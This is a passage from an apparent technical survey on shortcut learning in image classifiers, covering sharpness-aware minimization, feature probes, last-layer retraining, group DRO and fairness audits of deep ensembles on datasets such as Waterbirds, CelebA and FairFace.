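Good tuning with group labels can also produce much of the improvement usually credited to training with them. In the same study, with worst-group selection for both methods, group DRO beat ERM by 7.2 points on CelebA and by 1.6 on Waterbirds. The Waterbirds difference was well within the variation between runs. Networks trained with ASAM were also chosen by worst-group selection, but they scored 13 points below this ERM baseline on Waterbirds and more than 30 below it on CelebA.

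## Measurements of what the network has learned

Worst-group accuracy measures a network's predictions. The inner layers may encode the bird well even when the final layer relies on the background, so averaging or SAM could improve a network's features without improving its worst-group accuracy. The Waterbirds results of Ji and colleagues suggest this, since SAM's lead over ERM was larger after they fine-tuned the last layer.

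### Probes

A linear probe measures how well one can read a feature out of a network. As in last-layer retraining, the researcher fits a new linear classifier to the outputs of the frozen layers. Let $\phi(x)$ be those outputs for image $x$, and let $a(x)$ be the true value of some feature, such as land or water for the background. Let $D_{\text{bal}}$ be a data distribution in which every combination of feature values is equally common. The researcher fits the probe $u$ to a sample from $D_{\text{bal}}$ and computes its error on new images from the same distribution:

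$$\text{probe error}=P_{x\sim D_{\text{bal}}}\big[u(\phi(x))\ne a(x)\big].$$

A probe for bird type could score well using only the background if the data were not balanced across groups. Fitting the probe on group-balanced data is the same as retraining the last layer on that data. A second probe, fitted to background labels, measures how well the network encodes the shortcut.

### SAM improves both kinds of feature

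Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024) used such probes to compare SAM with ordinary SGD in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on CelebA and Waterbirds and trained small networks from scratch on two artificial datasets. CIFAR-MNIST joins a photograph of an aeroplane or a car to a handwritten 0 or 1, and FMNIST-MNIST joins an item of clothing to a digit. The table gives the mean probe error and its standard deviation over four runs.

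| Dataset | Feature | SGD | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour (core) | 10.9% ± 1.2 | 8.7% ± 0.5 |
| CelebA | Gender (spurious) | 20.9% ± 0.9 | 15.1% ± 1.1 |
| Waterbirds | Bird type (core) | 11.7% ± 2.3 | 7.8% ± 0.5 |
| Waterbirds | Background (spurious) | 21.8% ± 1.0 | 19.7% ± 2.0 |
| CIFAR-MNIST | Digit | 0.1% ± 0.0 | 0.1% ± 0.0 |
| CIFAR-MNIST | Photograph | 12.7% ± 1.1 | 10.2% ± 0.5 |
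| FMNIST-MNIST | Digit | 5.8% ± 4.2 | 0.3% ± 0.1 |
| FMNIST-MNIST | Clothing | 11.6% ± 1.9 | 10.5% ± 0.4 |

SAM cut the error in reading out the core feature by a fifth on CelebA and by a third on Waterbirds. It also made the spurious feature easier to read out. On CelebA, gender (the spurious feature) improved more than hair colour (the core feature), but on Waterbirds the gain for background was small enough to be noise.

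Springer and colleagues call the feature with the lower probe error under SGD "easy" and the other one "hard". These names can mislead, because most papers on shortcuts treat the spurious feature as the easy one, while here the easy feature on CelebA and Waterbirds is the core one. The hard features that the paper reports SAM helps with on these two datasets are therefore gender and background. CIFAR-MNIST is closer to the usual case, since the digit is the simple cue and the photograph the neglected one. There SAM lowered the probe error for the photograph by 2.5 points, although the digit predicted the label perfectly in training.

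The order of difficulty may also depend on the setup. Springer and colleagues shrank the Waterbirds images to 96 pixels a side to save computation. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), used larger images and a ResNet-50. Their background probe was right on about 91% of its worst group, about as accurate as their bird probe.

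### How SAM could balance features

The explanation Springer and colleagues propose does not involve flatness. It starts from a simplified network whose output is the sum of an easy and a hard feature, $f(x)=v_e\phi_e(x)+v_h\phi_h(x)$, with labels $y=\pm1$ and the logistic loss. For training example $i$, the gradient with respect to the earlier layers is $-y_i\lambda_ig_i$, where

$$\lambda_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,y_if(x_i)}},\qquad g_i=v_e\nabla\phi_e(x_i)+v_h\nabla\phi_h(x_i).$$

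The number $\lambda_i$ is the example's weight in the update. It is close to zero when the network is confidently right and close to one when it is confidently wrong. The vector $g_i$ contains the changes that would strengthen each feature, scaled by how much the final layer uses that feature.

SAM computes this gradient after a step uphill. In a version that perturbs only the final layer, the step changes the weight of the easy feature to

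$$\tilde v_e=v_e-\frac{\rho}{N}\,\overline{\lambda_i\,y_i\,\phi_e(x_i)},$$

where the bar denotes the average over the batch and $N$ is the length of the final layer's gradient. The same formula holds for $v_h$. The more consistently a feature points to the correct label, the more the step reduces its weight. Springer and colleagues confirmed that a larger $\rho$ raised the ratio $\tilde v_h/\tilde v_e$, while the ratio of the unperturbed weights hardly moved.

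With this change in the ratio, the easy feature contributes less, so the network is less confident about examples that the easy feature already explains. Their weights $\lambda_i$ rise, and more of the batch contributes to the update. The hard feature also gets a larger share of $g_i$, so the network learns it faster relative to the easy one.

To separate the two effects, Springer and colleagues built a toy dataset with four input numbers. The first two form a simple linear pattern, and the other two form a pair of interleaved spirals. Either pattern alone determines the label. Their network processes the two patterns separately, so they could measure the quality of each feature without fitting a probe. SGD predicted the labels perfectly but learned the spiral poorly. The version of SAM that perturbs only the final layer learned the spiral better as $\rho$ grew.

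They then trained with plain SGD but replaced the ratio $v_h/v_e$ with a fixed value in only one part of the gradient. Changing it in $\lambda_i$ alone reproduced the first effect, and in $g_i$ alone the second. Each change reduced the error on the spiral by a similar amount, and both together did as well as SAM, so the two effects fully account for SAM's advantage in this toy problem. The advantage survived several kinds of added noise but shrank with very large batches.

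On CelebA and Waterbirds, Springer and colleagues found that SAM spreads the weights $\lambda_i$ more evenly. They could not check the effect on learning speed on these datasets, because SAM perturbs every layer and a real network does not store its features separately.

Springer and colleagues compare the more even weighting to group DRO, but the two can have opposite effects on a minority. The basic toy dataset has no exceptions, because both features are always right. Suppose instead that the easy feature is a shortcut that contributes $+3$ to the correct answer on ordinary images and $-3$ on the 5% that are exceptions, while the core feature contributes $+1$ on all of them. The weights $\lambda_i$ are then 0.018 for ordinary images and 0.88 for exceptions, so the exceptions supply 72% of the total weight. If SAM's step halves the shortcut's contribution, the weights become 0.076 and 0.62,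 and the exceptions' share drops to 30%. The weights are more even, but the images that most strongly contradict the shortcut have less influence. By contrast, Barsbey and colleagues argue that large learning rates *increase* the exceptions' share of the loss.

The direction may differ on Waterbirds, where the bird was easier to read out than the background. Springer and colleagues found that SAM gives more weight to images that the harder feature fits poorly. Here the harder feature is the background, so these images should include birds on misleading backgrounds. The mechanism favours whichever feature the network has learned less well, whether or not that feature defines the label.

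### Why the final layer can hide better features

Last-layer retraining shows how far a network's predictions can fall short of what its features allow. Kirichenko and colleagues report the following accuracies for two final layers trained on the same frozen features. The first number is worst-group accuracy, and the number in brackets is average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training set.

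| Dataset | Original final layer | Retrained final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% (98.1%) | 92.9% (94.2%) |
| CelebA | 46.9% (95.3%) | 88.3% (91.3%) |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% (82.8%) | 74.7% (82.1%) |
| CivilComments | 55.6% (92.1%) | 70.1% (87.2%) |

The original final layer is reasonable for its purpose, since it has the higher average accuracy on all four datasets. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's score for a Waterbirds picture is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. A final layer can therefore increase or reduce the influence of the background without changing what the network has learned about the bird.

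A simplified calculation gives a sense of the sizes involved. Suppose that the two classes are equally common, that the network always recognises the background, and that its reading of the bird is a number $z$. This number follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of $d$ for waterbirds and $-d$ for landbirds. If backgrounds match birds in 95% of the training images, the most accurate final layer for those images predicts "waterbird" whenever

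$$2dz+a\,\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05}>0,$$

where $a$ is $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land. The background term is always $+2.9$ or $-2.9$. On balanced data, the most accurate layer has no such term.

Setting $d=1.19$ matches SGD's 11.7% probe error on bird type. The layer fitted to the skewed data then has 99% accuracy on majority images and 48% on minority images, while the layer fitted to balanced data has 88% on both. Raising $d$ to 1.42 matches SAM's probe error of 7.8% and raises the skewed layer's minority accuracy from 48% to 65%, which is still far below the 88% that the poorer features ($d=1.19$) reach with a balanced layer.

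SAM's measured gains on Waterbirds without retraining have been less consistent than this calculation suggests. The calculation assumes that the network recognises every background from the start. SAM may also improve how the network encodes the background, which would strengthen the shortcut and offset part of the gain. A real network also fits its final layer to images it has largely memorised, so the training loss gives little indication of how often it recognises the bird incorrectly in new images.

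### What improves features and what only reweights them

Group DRO raises worst-group accuracy far more than SAM does. To test whether it also produces much better features, Izmailov and colleagues retrained the final layers of networks trained with ERM and with group DRO. They had stopped group DRO training at its best validation score. The table gives worst-group accuracy before and after retraining.

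| Dataset | ERM | ERM, retrained | Group DRO | Group DRO, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9% | 91.1% | 90.7% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 44.0% | 89.4% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.5% | 72.6% | 73.5% | 73.3% |
| CivilComments | 61.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 77.3% |

After retraining, the two methods are within two points of each other on every dataset. Group DRO's large advantage therefore comes almost entirely from a better final layer. Retraining hardly changed Group DRO's best networks, which suggests they already weighted their features about as well as possible.

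Strong regularization did not improve the features much either. Izmailov and colleagues varied the penalty on large weights. On CelebA, the network trained without any penalty had the lowest worst-group accuracy, about 5 points below the best, but after retraining it had the highest. The penalty made the final layer rely less on gender but did not help the earlier layers recognise blond hair. Stopping training early likewise improved the predictions of some methods but not their features.

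Data augmentation sometimes made the features worse. Random Erasing, which covers a random block of each training image, lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after retraining. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that it makes the network rely more on the background, because the block is more likely to hide the whole bird than the whole background.

The choice of network and pretraining mattered much more. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models each on Waterbirds and CelebA, and 40 each on a satellite image dataset and a chest X-ray dataset. On every dataset except the X-rays, a model's average accuracy on the training distribution closely predicted its worst-group accuracy after retraining. Each extra point of average accuracy went with 3.9 more points of worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 4.6 more on CelebA. The relation was weak on the X-rays. That dataset has no images of healthy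 patients with the chest drain that serves as the shortcut, so the researchers could not balance the groups for retraining.

This pattern gives some reason to expect better features from any method that raises average accuracy. In Springer and colleagues' experiments, SAM lowered average test error by 0.6 points on Waterbirds and 0.4 on CelebA. If the slopes seen across architectures also applied to SAM, worst-group accuracy after retraining would rise by 2.3 and 1.8 points. The probe errors for bird type and hair colour fell by 3.9 and 2.2 points. These measures differ, since the probe figures are average errors on balanced data, and a trend across architectures may not hold across training methods. Still, SAM's effect on the core features is not much larger than would be expected from its gain in average accuracy.

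Waterbirds is a poor dataset for measuring such improvements, because much of a network's information about birds comes from pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues fitted a final layer to a ResNet-50 that had been pretrained on ImageNet but never trained on Waterbirds, and it reached 88.2% accuracy on the worst group. Training the network on Waterbirds before fitting the final layer raised this to 92.9%. For a larger network with more pretraining, the two figures were 94.0% and 94.3%, which leaves almost no room for a better training method to improve the result.

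Izmailov and colleagues ask whether any method can learn substantially better features than ERM for a given network. They list ensembles as one candidate, but they did not test ensembles or weight averaging.

### Features of averaged networks

The available evidence on averaged weights comes from OfficeHome. Ramé and colleagues took networks trained on every domain except art, refitted the final layer on some of the art images, and tested on art. The table compares features from ERM, a DiWA average of 20 networks, and ImageNet pretraining alone.

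| Features | No art images | 20% of art images | 80% of art images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet pretraining only | – | 61.2% | 74.4% |
| ERM | 62.9% | 68.0% | 74.7% |
| DiWA | 67.3% | 70.4% | 78.1% |

DiWA kept an advantage of 2.4 points with 20% of the art images and 3.4 points with 80%. All the networks had their final layers refitted on art images, so this gain does not come only from a final layer that suits art better. With 80% of the art images, ERM training on the other three domains added almost nothing to ImageNet pretraining, whereas the averaged network was 3.7 points better than pretraining alone.

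Probes gave a similar result for SAM under diversity shift. Springer and colleagues trained networks on all but one domain of OfficeHome, PACS and VLCS, then fitted a probe on the domain they had left out. Probes were more accurate on SAM's features than on SGD's for all three datasets. On the art domain of OfficeHome, for example, accuracy was 70.9% with SAM and 68.7% with SGD. They do not report how much these figures vary between runs.

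These measurements are of diversity shift and may not carry over to a shortcut that every network shares. Ramé and colleagues did not repeat the experiment on Colored MNIST, where retraining the averaged network could have shown whether it still encoded the digits' shapes.

### Whether retraining the last layer is enough

Even if SAM or averaging improves the core features, a user still needs a way to make the predictions depend on them. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, examined how balanced the data for retraining the last layer must be. They refitted this layer in ERM networks on held-out data in its original proportions, on data balanced by class, and on data balanced by group.

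| Dataset | Original proportions | Balanced by class | Balanced by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.0% | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| CelebA | 41.9% | 73.7% | 87.0% |
| CivilComments | 57.6% | 80.4% | 81.8% |
| MultiNLI | 64.6% | 64.7% | 70.8% |

The held-out Waterbirds images already have an even split of backgrounds within each class, so the high Waterbirds score in the first column is not evidence that unbalanced data is enough. On CelebA, where the held-out images are as skewed as the training images, retraining on data in the original proportions gave a worst-group accuracy of 42%. MultiNLI's classes are already about equally common, so balancing them changed nothing.

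The retraining data does not have to be perfectly balanced. When LaBonte and colleagues varied the number of worst-group examples in it, the first quarter of those examples produced on average two thirds of the total improvement.

LaBonte and colleagues also reported a "free lunch". They trained on 95% of the data, refitted the last layer on the remaining 5%, and balanced the classes in both steps. On three of the four datasets, this beat class-balanced training on all the data by up to 17 points. The improvement was hard to explain because both parts had the same imbalance between groups. If refitting on more of the same data were enough, a user could use SAM's better features without finding extra minority examples.

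Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that retraining on held-out data raised worst-group accuracy sharply when that data had better group balance than the training data, but did not improve on ERM when the balance was the same. Their measurements did not support their initial hypothesis that training images of one class collapse to nearly identical features, dominated by the majority, while held-out images do not. The collapse did not seem to occur within the usual length of training.

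They attribute the success of class balancing mainly to the same cause, because balancing the classes also changes the balance between groups. In CelebA, giving blond people half of the total weight raises the share of blond men from 0.9% to 2.9%. Refitting can also correct for poor class balancing in the first stage of training. Neither SAM nor weight averaging changes the balance of the data, so anyone who wants to benefit from the features they produce still needs examples in which the shortcut fails, or a way to give such examples more weight.

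Even balanced data may not be enough if the features themselves mix the two cues. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, tested this on images that join a handwritten digit, the shortcut, to a photograph that defines the label. They replaced one half of the image at a time with the same half of another image and measured how much the network's output changed. With $E_{\text{core}}$ for the change after replacing the photograph and $E_{\text{spu}}$ for the change after replacing the digit, their measure is

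$$\text{core effect}=\mathbb E\left[\frac{E_{\text{core}}}{E_{\text{core}}+E_{\text{spu}}}\right].$$

The core effect was 69.9% for ERM and 81.6% after last-layer retraining. It was 95.6% for a network trained on images whose digits carried no information about the label, so retraining removed less than half of the digit's excess influence.

Chew and Wang trace the remainder to the pooling step just before the final layer, which averages each feature over all positions in the image. A single feature often responded to the digit in one place and to the photograph in another. Pooling adds these responses together, so a linear layer cannot reduce one without reducing the other. Chew and Wang replaced the plain average with a weighted one and trained the weights together with the final layer on balanced data, which raised the core effect to 95.2%.

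This remedy suits their images well because the two cues always occupy separate halves of the image. The bird and the background in Waterbirds are also mostly separate, but in CelebA portraits the cues to gender and hair colour overlap.

Retraining the final layer also has limits on standard ImageNet networks, which tend to classify images by texture when texture and shape conflict. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the final layer of one such network on images with altered textures, and the share of conflicting images it classified by shape rose from 21% to 34%. Training the whole network on those images raised the share to 81%.

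## Audits of deep ensembles by demographic group

Few researchers have tested ordinary ensembles on Waterbirds. Fairness researchers have tested them on photographs, X-rays and census records, and disagree about whether ensembles help the groups that single networks serve worst. Ko, D'souza and colleagues (2023) found in *FAIR-Ensemble* that these groups gain more than others. Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) found in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* that ensembles can widen the gaps between groups. Both teams studied deep ensembles, which average the predictions of networks trained on the same data with different random seeds.

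### Larger gains for the hardest classes

Ko and colleagues trained ensembles of 20 networks on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which contain small photographs in 100 and 200 classes respectively. They picked the ten classes on which one base network did best and the ten on which it did worst. The table gives the ensembles' smallest and largest gains over the base network across six architectures, in percentage points.

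| Dataset | Ten easiest classes | All classes | Ten hardest classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 1.1 to 3.5 | 3.1 to 6.4 | 7.1 to 12.9 |
| TinyImageNet | 1.1 to 3.9 | 5.4 to 7.6 | 5.2 to 12.5 |

Average accuracy levelled off after four or five networks, but accuracy on the hardest classes was still rising at 20 networks and flattened only slowly as the ensembles grew to 50.

The advantage of the hardest classes depends partly on the comparison. On TinyImageNet, five of the six architectures had gains on the hardest classes within about a point of their gains on the average class. The easiest classes also had little room to improve. But the ensemble removed a larger share of the errors on the easiest classes than on the hardest in nine of the 12 combinations of dataset and architecture. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, for example, it removed 27% of the errors on the easiest classes and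 19% on the hardest.

Choosing the hardest and easiest classes by the base network's own test accuracy also exaggerates the ensemble's gain on the hardest ones. Some of these were chosen because that network happened to do badly on them, and another single network would have scored higher. The same bias understates the gain on the easiest classes. Comparing the ensemble with the average accuracy of many single networks would have reduced this problem.

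On CelebA, Ko and colleagues studied a group, blond men, whose choice did not depend on the base network's results. They trained 20 ResNet-18 networks to recognise blond hair. Ensembling raised overall accuracy from 92.0% to 94.0% and accuracy on blond men from 9.4% to 21.8%. If they used the usual test set of 180 blond men, the base network classified 17 of them correctly and the ensemble about 39.

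This is the largest reported gain from plain averaging on a standard shortcut benchmark, but the base network may have been unusually poor. If its 9.4% accuracy on blond men were typical of the 20 networks, the bound given earlier would limit a majority vote to 18.8%, and the ensemble exceeded that. Either most of the other networks did better than the base network, or the networks that were right were more confident than those that were wrong, which raises accuracy when one averages predictions instead of counting votes. In the experiments of Kenfack and colleagues, a single ResNet-18 scored 32%, and voting seems to have added about 5 points. The ensemble of Ko and colleagues gained more but still misclassified 78% of blond men.

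Ko and colleagues' results on census records are too noisy to add much. The task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. For high earners in the census category "Amer-Indian-Eskimo", accuracy rose from 26.3% to 28.9% with ten small neural networks. The first figure matches 5 correct predictions out of 19, so the gain is about half a correct prediction. With decision trees, they describe an improvement for this group and for Black high earners, but their table shows no change for either.

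### Why hard classes improve for longer

Ko and colleagues attribute the gains to disagreement between networks. They measure it by churn, the share of test images on which two networks predict different classes. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, churn was 39.9% on the hardest classes and 7.8% on the easiest. Across architectures, the correlation between churn and the gain in accuracy was 0.975 on CIFAR-100 and 0.93 on TinyImageNet. They conclude that poor accuracy on the hardest classes does not come from a systematic failure. Most of the variation came from the order of the training images, since changing only that order made the runs differ about as much as also changing the initial weights and augmentations.

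Disagreement makes a gain possible but does not guarantee one. Let $r$ again be the probability that a network is right about an image in a two-class task. If $r=0.9$, a majority vote of five independently trained networks is right 99% of the time, and adding more networks barely helps. If $r=0.55$, a vote of five is right 59% of the time and a vote of 21 is right 68% of the time, so accuracy keeps rising slowly. Hard groups contain more images of this kind, which may be why their accuracy improves for longer as networks are added. But if $r=0.45$, a vote of five is right only 41% of the time and a vote of 21 only 32%. Churn is equally high at 0.55 and 0.45, so it cannot distinguish images that voting helps from images that it harms.

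*Are Ensembles Getting Better all the Time?* (2023) proves that adding members eventually improves accuracy where the limiting prediction is correct, and eventually lowers it where the limiting prediction ranks the correct class last. With many classes, an ensemble can be right even when most of its members are wrong, because the correct class only needs more support than any other class. On TinyImageNet's ten hardest classes, a single ResNet-50 was right 22.0% of the time and the ensemble 28.1%. Wrong votes on TinyImageNet can be spread over 199 classes, while on Waterbirds or CelebA they all go to the same class. Results on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are therefore a poor guide to what happens when a two-class model relies on a misleading shortcut.

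### Wider gaps in error rates

Schweighofer and colleagues trained 1,000 networks of five architectures and combined them in ensembles of ten. They trained some networks on faces from the FairFace dataset to predict age (under 40, or 40 and over), gender or race (white or non-white), and tested them on FairFace and on UTKFace, a collection of faces from other sources. They trained the rest to recognise CheXpert chest X-rays with no abnormal finding. Grouping the people by age, gender or race gave 15 tasks.

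They used three standard measures of the gap between an advantaged group (1) and a disadvantaged group (0). Let PR be the share of a group that the model labels positive, TPR (the true positive rate) the share of actual positives that it labels positive, and FPR (the false positive rate) the share of actual negatives that it labels positive. Then

$$\text{SPD}=\text{PR}_1-\text{PR}_0,\qquad \text{EOD}=\text{TPR}_1-\text{TPR}_0,$$

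$$\text{AOD}=\tfrac12|\text{TPR}_1-\text{TPR}_0|+\tfrac12|\text{FPR}_1-\text{FPR}_0|.$$

The names stand for statistical parity difference, equal opportunity difference and average odds difference. For each metric, zero means no gap. The table shows the change in accuracy and in each gap, in percentage points, from the average single ResNet-50 to an ensemble of ten.

| Test data | Predicted | Groups | Accuracy | SPD | EOD | AOD |
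|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | Age | Gender | +2.2 | +2.2 | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| FairFace | Age | Race | +2.2 | +0.9 | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| FairFace | Gender | Age | +1.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| UTKFace | Age | Gender | +1.5 | +1.7 | +1.5 | +1.2 |
| UTKFace | Gender | Age | +0.9 | +0.1 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| UTKFace | Race | Age | +2.1 | +1.3 | +0.7 | 0.0 |

Some ensembles narrowed a gap, but the largest changes widened one. On CheXpert, the EOD between age groups rose by 0.8 points. In the tasks where averaging changed the gaps, the changes were larger for larger networks. In most cases the effect appeared with every architecture tested, and no architecture consistently stood out.

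The single networks already had most of the gap, so an audit that measured only the effect of averaging would miss the larger part. When the single networks predicted age on FairFace, the EOD between men and women was 15.3 points, and averaging raised it to 17.1.

In a supplementary analysis, Schweighofer and colleagues found that accuracy rose significantly for both groups in every task, and that no group's true positive rate fell significantly. Ko and colleagues judged their ensembles by accuracy per group, and by that measure Schweighofer's ensembles also helped both groups. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which measure to use.

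### How every group can gain while the gap grows

Suppose a classifier predicts whether people are "old", and the test set contains 100 each of older men, older women, younger men and younger women. The invented numbers below follow the pattern that Schweighofer and colleagues found on FairFace.

| | Single network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Older men labelled old | 80 | 83 |
| Older women labelled old | 65 | 65 |
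| Younger men labelled old | 18 | 15 |
| Younger women labelled old | 11 | 6 |
| Accuracy on men | 81.0% | 84.0% |
| Accuracy on women | 77.0% | 79.5% |
| SPD | 11.0 points | 13.5 points |
| EOD | 15 points | 18 points |
| AOD | 11.0 points | 13.5 points |

Accuracy rises for both men and women, but all three gaps grow. The gain among women comes entirely from younger women. Older women have the lowest accuracy of the four groups, and it stays at 65%.

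Worst-group accuracy, as researchers compute it on Waterbirds and CelebA, would show this lack of progress because it separates people by label as well as by gender. Accuracy on all women hides it. A gap between groups can also mislead, because it can shrink when one group does worse. Rystrøm, Fu and Russell (2025), in *OxEnsemble*, point out that a medical classifier that labels everyone healthy has an EOD of zero but misses every sick patient. If fewer than 10% of patients are sick, it is also more than 90% accurate.

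### Do the errors repeat from run to run?

Both sets of results might arise because averaging helps a group only if its errors vary from run to run. In the earlier decomposition, these varying errors are variance, while errors that recur across runs are mostly bias. Hidayat found this pattern with planted backgrounds, where ensembles gained most when runs differed in how much they relied on the background.

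Schweighofer and colleagues propose much the same cause. They measure how much the members of an ensemble differ in the probability $p_n$ that each assigns to the correct label:

$$\text{diversity}=\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N p_n\Big)-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\log p_n,$$

averaged over the test images. In the six tasks they show as examples, diversity differed substantially between groups where averaging changed the gaps, and hardly at all where it did not.

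This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the formula gives exactly the amount by which averaging reduces the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$. A group with high diversity is by definition one for which the ensemble's loss improves a lot, so its accuracy naturally tends to improve too. The measure does not explain why the networks differ.

A controlled experiment by Schweighofer and colleagues gives better support. They built images from pairs of pictures of T-shirts or shirts, using the same picture twice for one group and two different pictures of the same class for the other. Networks could rely on either picture in the second group, so they could differ more. Averaging ten networks raised overall accuracy from 89.4% to 92.4% and the EOD from 8.0 to 13.3 points. The group with duplicated pictures showed no significant change. However, a second picture also provides more information about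 the label, so the groups differed in difficulty as well as in diversity.

Ko and colleagues' results on corrupted images also fit this account. When they added noise, snow and other distortions to CIFAR-100, the relative gain on the hardest classes rose from about 20% with the mildest distortions to 40% with the most severe. The distortions make the images look unfamiliar but do not suggest any particular wrong class.

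The networks may be using a shortcut in the FairFace results for age and gender. If men and women in the test set were equally likely to be 40 or over, the SPD would be a weighted average of the differences in true and false positive rates. For single networks, those differences are 15.3 and about 7.3 points, but the SPD is 17.3, so a larger share of the men than of the women must be 40 or over. Schweighofer and colleagues describe FairFace as free of such imbalances, but their own figures contradict this for age and gender. If the training set is similar, a male face is weak evidence of being older, and relying on this cue could lead the networks to misclassify older women.

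Averaging raised the true positive rate for men but not for women, and it reduced false positives more for women than for men. The improvement was larger where gender points to the right answer. This pattern would appear if the networks all relied on gender, but other differences between the faces could also produce it, and the researchers did not test which cues the networks used.

The account fits the blond men in CelebA less well. The shortcut misleads the networks about this group more than any other, yet Ko and colleagues report a gain of 12 points. The account can explain this only if it is applied image by image, with some errors in a group varying between networks and others recurring. Their conclusion that the failures are not systematic may hold for many CIFAR-100 images, but it is hard to extend to the 78% of blond men whom an ensemble of 20 networks still misclassified. Their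 churn figures cover CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, not CelebA.

When the face networks predicted race, averaging reduced the SPD between age groups by 0.4 points on FairFace but raised it by 1.3 points on UTKFace. The same networks were tested on both datasets, so the effect of averaging on a gap also depends on the test images.

Neither team counted how many networks misclassified each image in a group where a shortcut predicts the wrong label. That count would test the explanation directly, and it requires only stored predictions from the networks each team had already trained.

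### Later audits

Claucich, Hooker and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness of Deep Ensembles*, repeated the test with demographic groups. Hooker is also an author of *FAIR-Ensemble*. The team trained 20 networks on each of five splits of CelebA and CheXpert, and found that accuracy rose for both men and women as the ensembles grew. On CelebA, accuracy rose by 1.5 points for men, for whom the networks performed worse, and by 0.7 for women.

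This supports the optimistic view for groups that are hard to classify, but it has little bearing on shortcuts. To avoid the known link between gender and hair colour, Claucich and colleagues first balanced CelebA so that blond men, other men, blond women and other women each had 4,350 images. They then varied the proportion of men. The gains above come from training on 80% men, a ratio they picked because it gave a smaller gap than equal numbers did.

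On CheXpert, when women made up 60% of the training data, ensembling improved performance on women so much that it overtook performance on men. The gap was smallest with three networks, then widened in favor of women as more were added. An audit of a single ensemble size could have reported either a narrower or a wider gap.

Rystrøm and colleagues examined when a majority vote is safe for a particular group. They use a condition called competence, from earlier work on voting. Let $W$ be the share of an ensemble's members that misclassify a given example. The ensemble is competent if

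$$P\big(t\le W<\tfrac12\big)\ \ge\ P\big(\tfrac12\le W\le 1-t\big)\quad\text{for every } t \text{ from } 0 \text{ up to } \tfrac12.$$

An ensemble is competent if majorities for the right answer, narrow or wide, are at least as common as matching majorities for the wrong one. *When are ensembles really effective?* (2023) proves that the majority vote of a competent ensemble is at least as accurate as its average member, and that the gain cannot exceed the average disagreement between two members. Rystrøm and colleagues apply the condition to the sick patients in each group, so the guarantee covers the group's recall, or true positive rate.

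If members err independently, the competence condition holds when every member's recall is above 50% and fails when every member's is below. In tests on two medical datasets, no group with recall below 50% met the condition. Failing it does not mean that voting does harm. At $t=0$ the condition requires the vote to be right on at least half of the examples, so a group such as CelebA's blond men fails it even if averaging helps them.

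Accuracy above 50% also doesn't guarantee that voting helps when networks tend to misclassify the same images. Suppose every network correctly classifies the same 45% of a group's images, and each remaining image is classified correctly in 40% of runs. A single network then scores 67% on average, but a majority vote over many networks scores only 45%.

### Separate thresholds for each group

To undo the wider gaps, Schweighofer and colleagues recommend Hardt post-processing, which sets a separate decision threshold for each group after training. They found that this works well with ensembles because the averaged probabilities are better calibrated, meaning they match actual frequencies more closely. For single networks, any threshold between 0.2 and 0.8 gave similar accuracy, and the best value varied widely between runs.

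On FairFace, with age as the label and gender as the group, separate thresholds reduced the ensemble's EOD from 17.1 to 15.7 points, close to a single network's. Accuracy rose from 81.6% to 81.8%. Weighting the networks unequally worked less well. Many of 2,000 random weightings looked promising on CheXpert, but the researchers found no reliable way to pick a good one in advance.

Thresholds do not carry over well to new data. Schweighofer and colleagues set them on FairFace, aiming for gaps of 5 points, and applied them to UTKFace. When the label was gender and the groups were young and old, the SPD fell only from 18.1 to 11.7 points. Changing thresholds also leaves the networks' features unchanged. A lower threshold for women would correctly label more of the older women in the example above as old, but it would also mislabel more younger women.

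Rystrøm and colleagues add that the method requires each person's group label at prediction time and plenty of held-out data. On a set of eye scans for glaucoma, with patients grouped by race, the EOD was above 11 points with this method and about 6 with a plain ensemble.

Their own method, OxEnsemble, adjusts every member before the vote. Each of 21 classifiers shares the same frozen features, trains on a different part of the data, and uses the held-out remainder to enforce a minimum recall for every group. The minimum must be well above 50% when a group is small. With $m$ positive cases for validation and $n$ for testing, the required recall is

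$$0.5+\frac z2\sqrt{\frac1m+\frac1n},$$

where $z$ is 1.645 for 95% confidence. With 30 cases in each set, this comes to 71%.

To compare methods, they averaged the best accuracy each could reach while keeping every group's recall above minimums from 50% to 100%.

| Method | Fitzpatrick17k (skin conditions) | HAM10000 (skin cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Single network (ERM) | 51.3% | 65.7% |
| Plain ensemble | 57.0% | 69.8% |
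| Ensemble with group thresholds | 58.9% | 69.2% |
| OxEnsemble | 67.7% | 71.1% |

The plain ensemble improved on a single network by 4 to 6 points, helped by the extra copies of images from minority groups that Rystrøm and colleagues included in training. On Fitzpatrick17k, enforcing a minimum recall in each member added almost 11 more points.

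## Comparisons across many models: average accuracy against worst-group accuracy

The audits compared ensembles with single networks, while other studies train networks by many methods and look for patterns in their scores. The three main studies of this kind did not test weight averaging, ensembles or SAM, but they give evidence on whether a method that raises average accuracy, particularly on unfamiliar domains, is likely to raise worst-group accuracy too.

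### How little the worst group adds to an average

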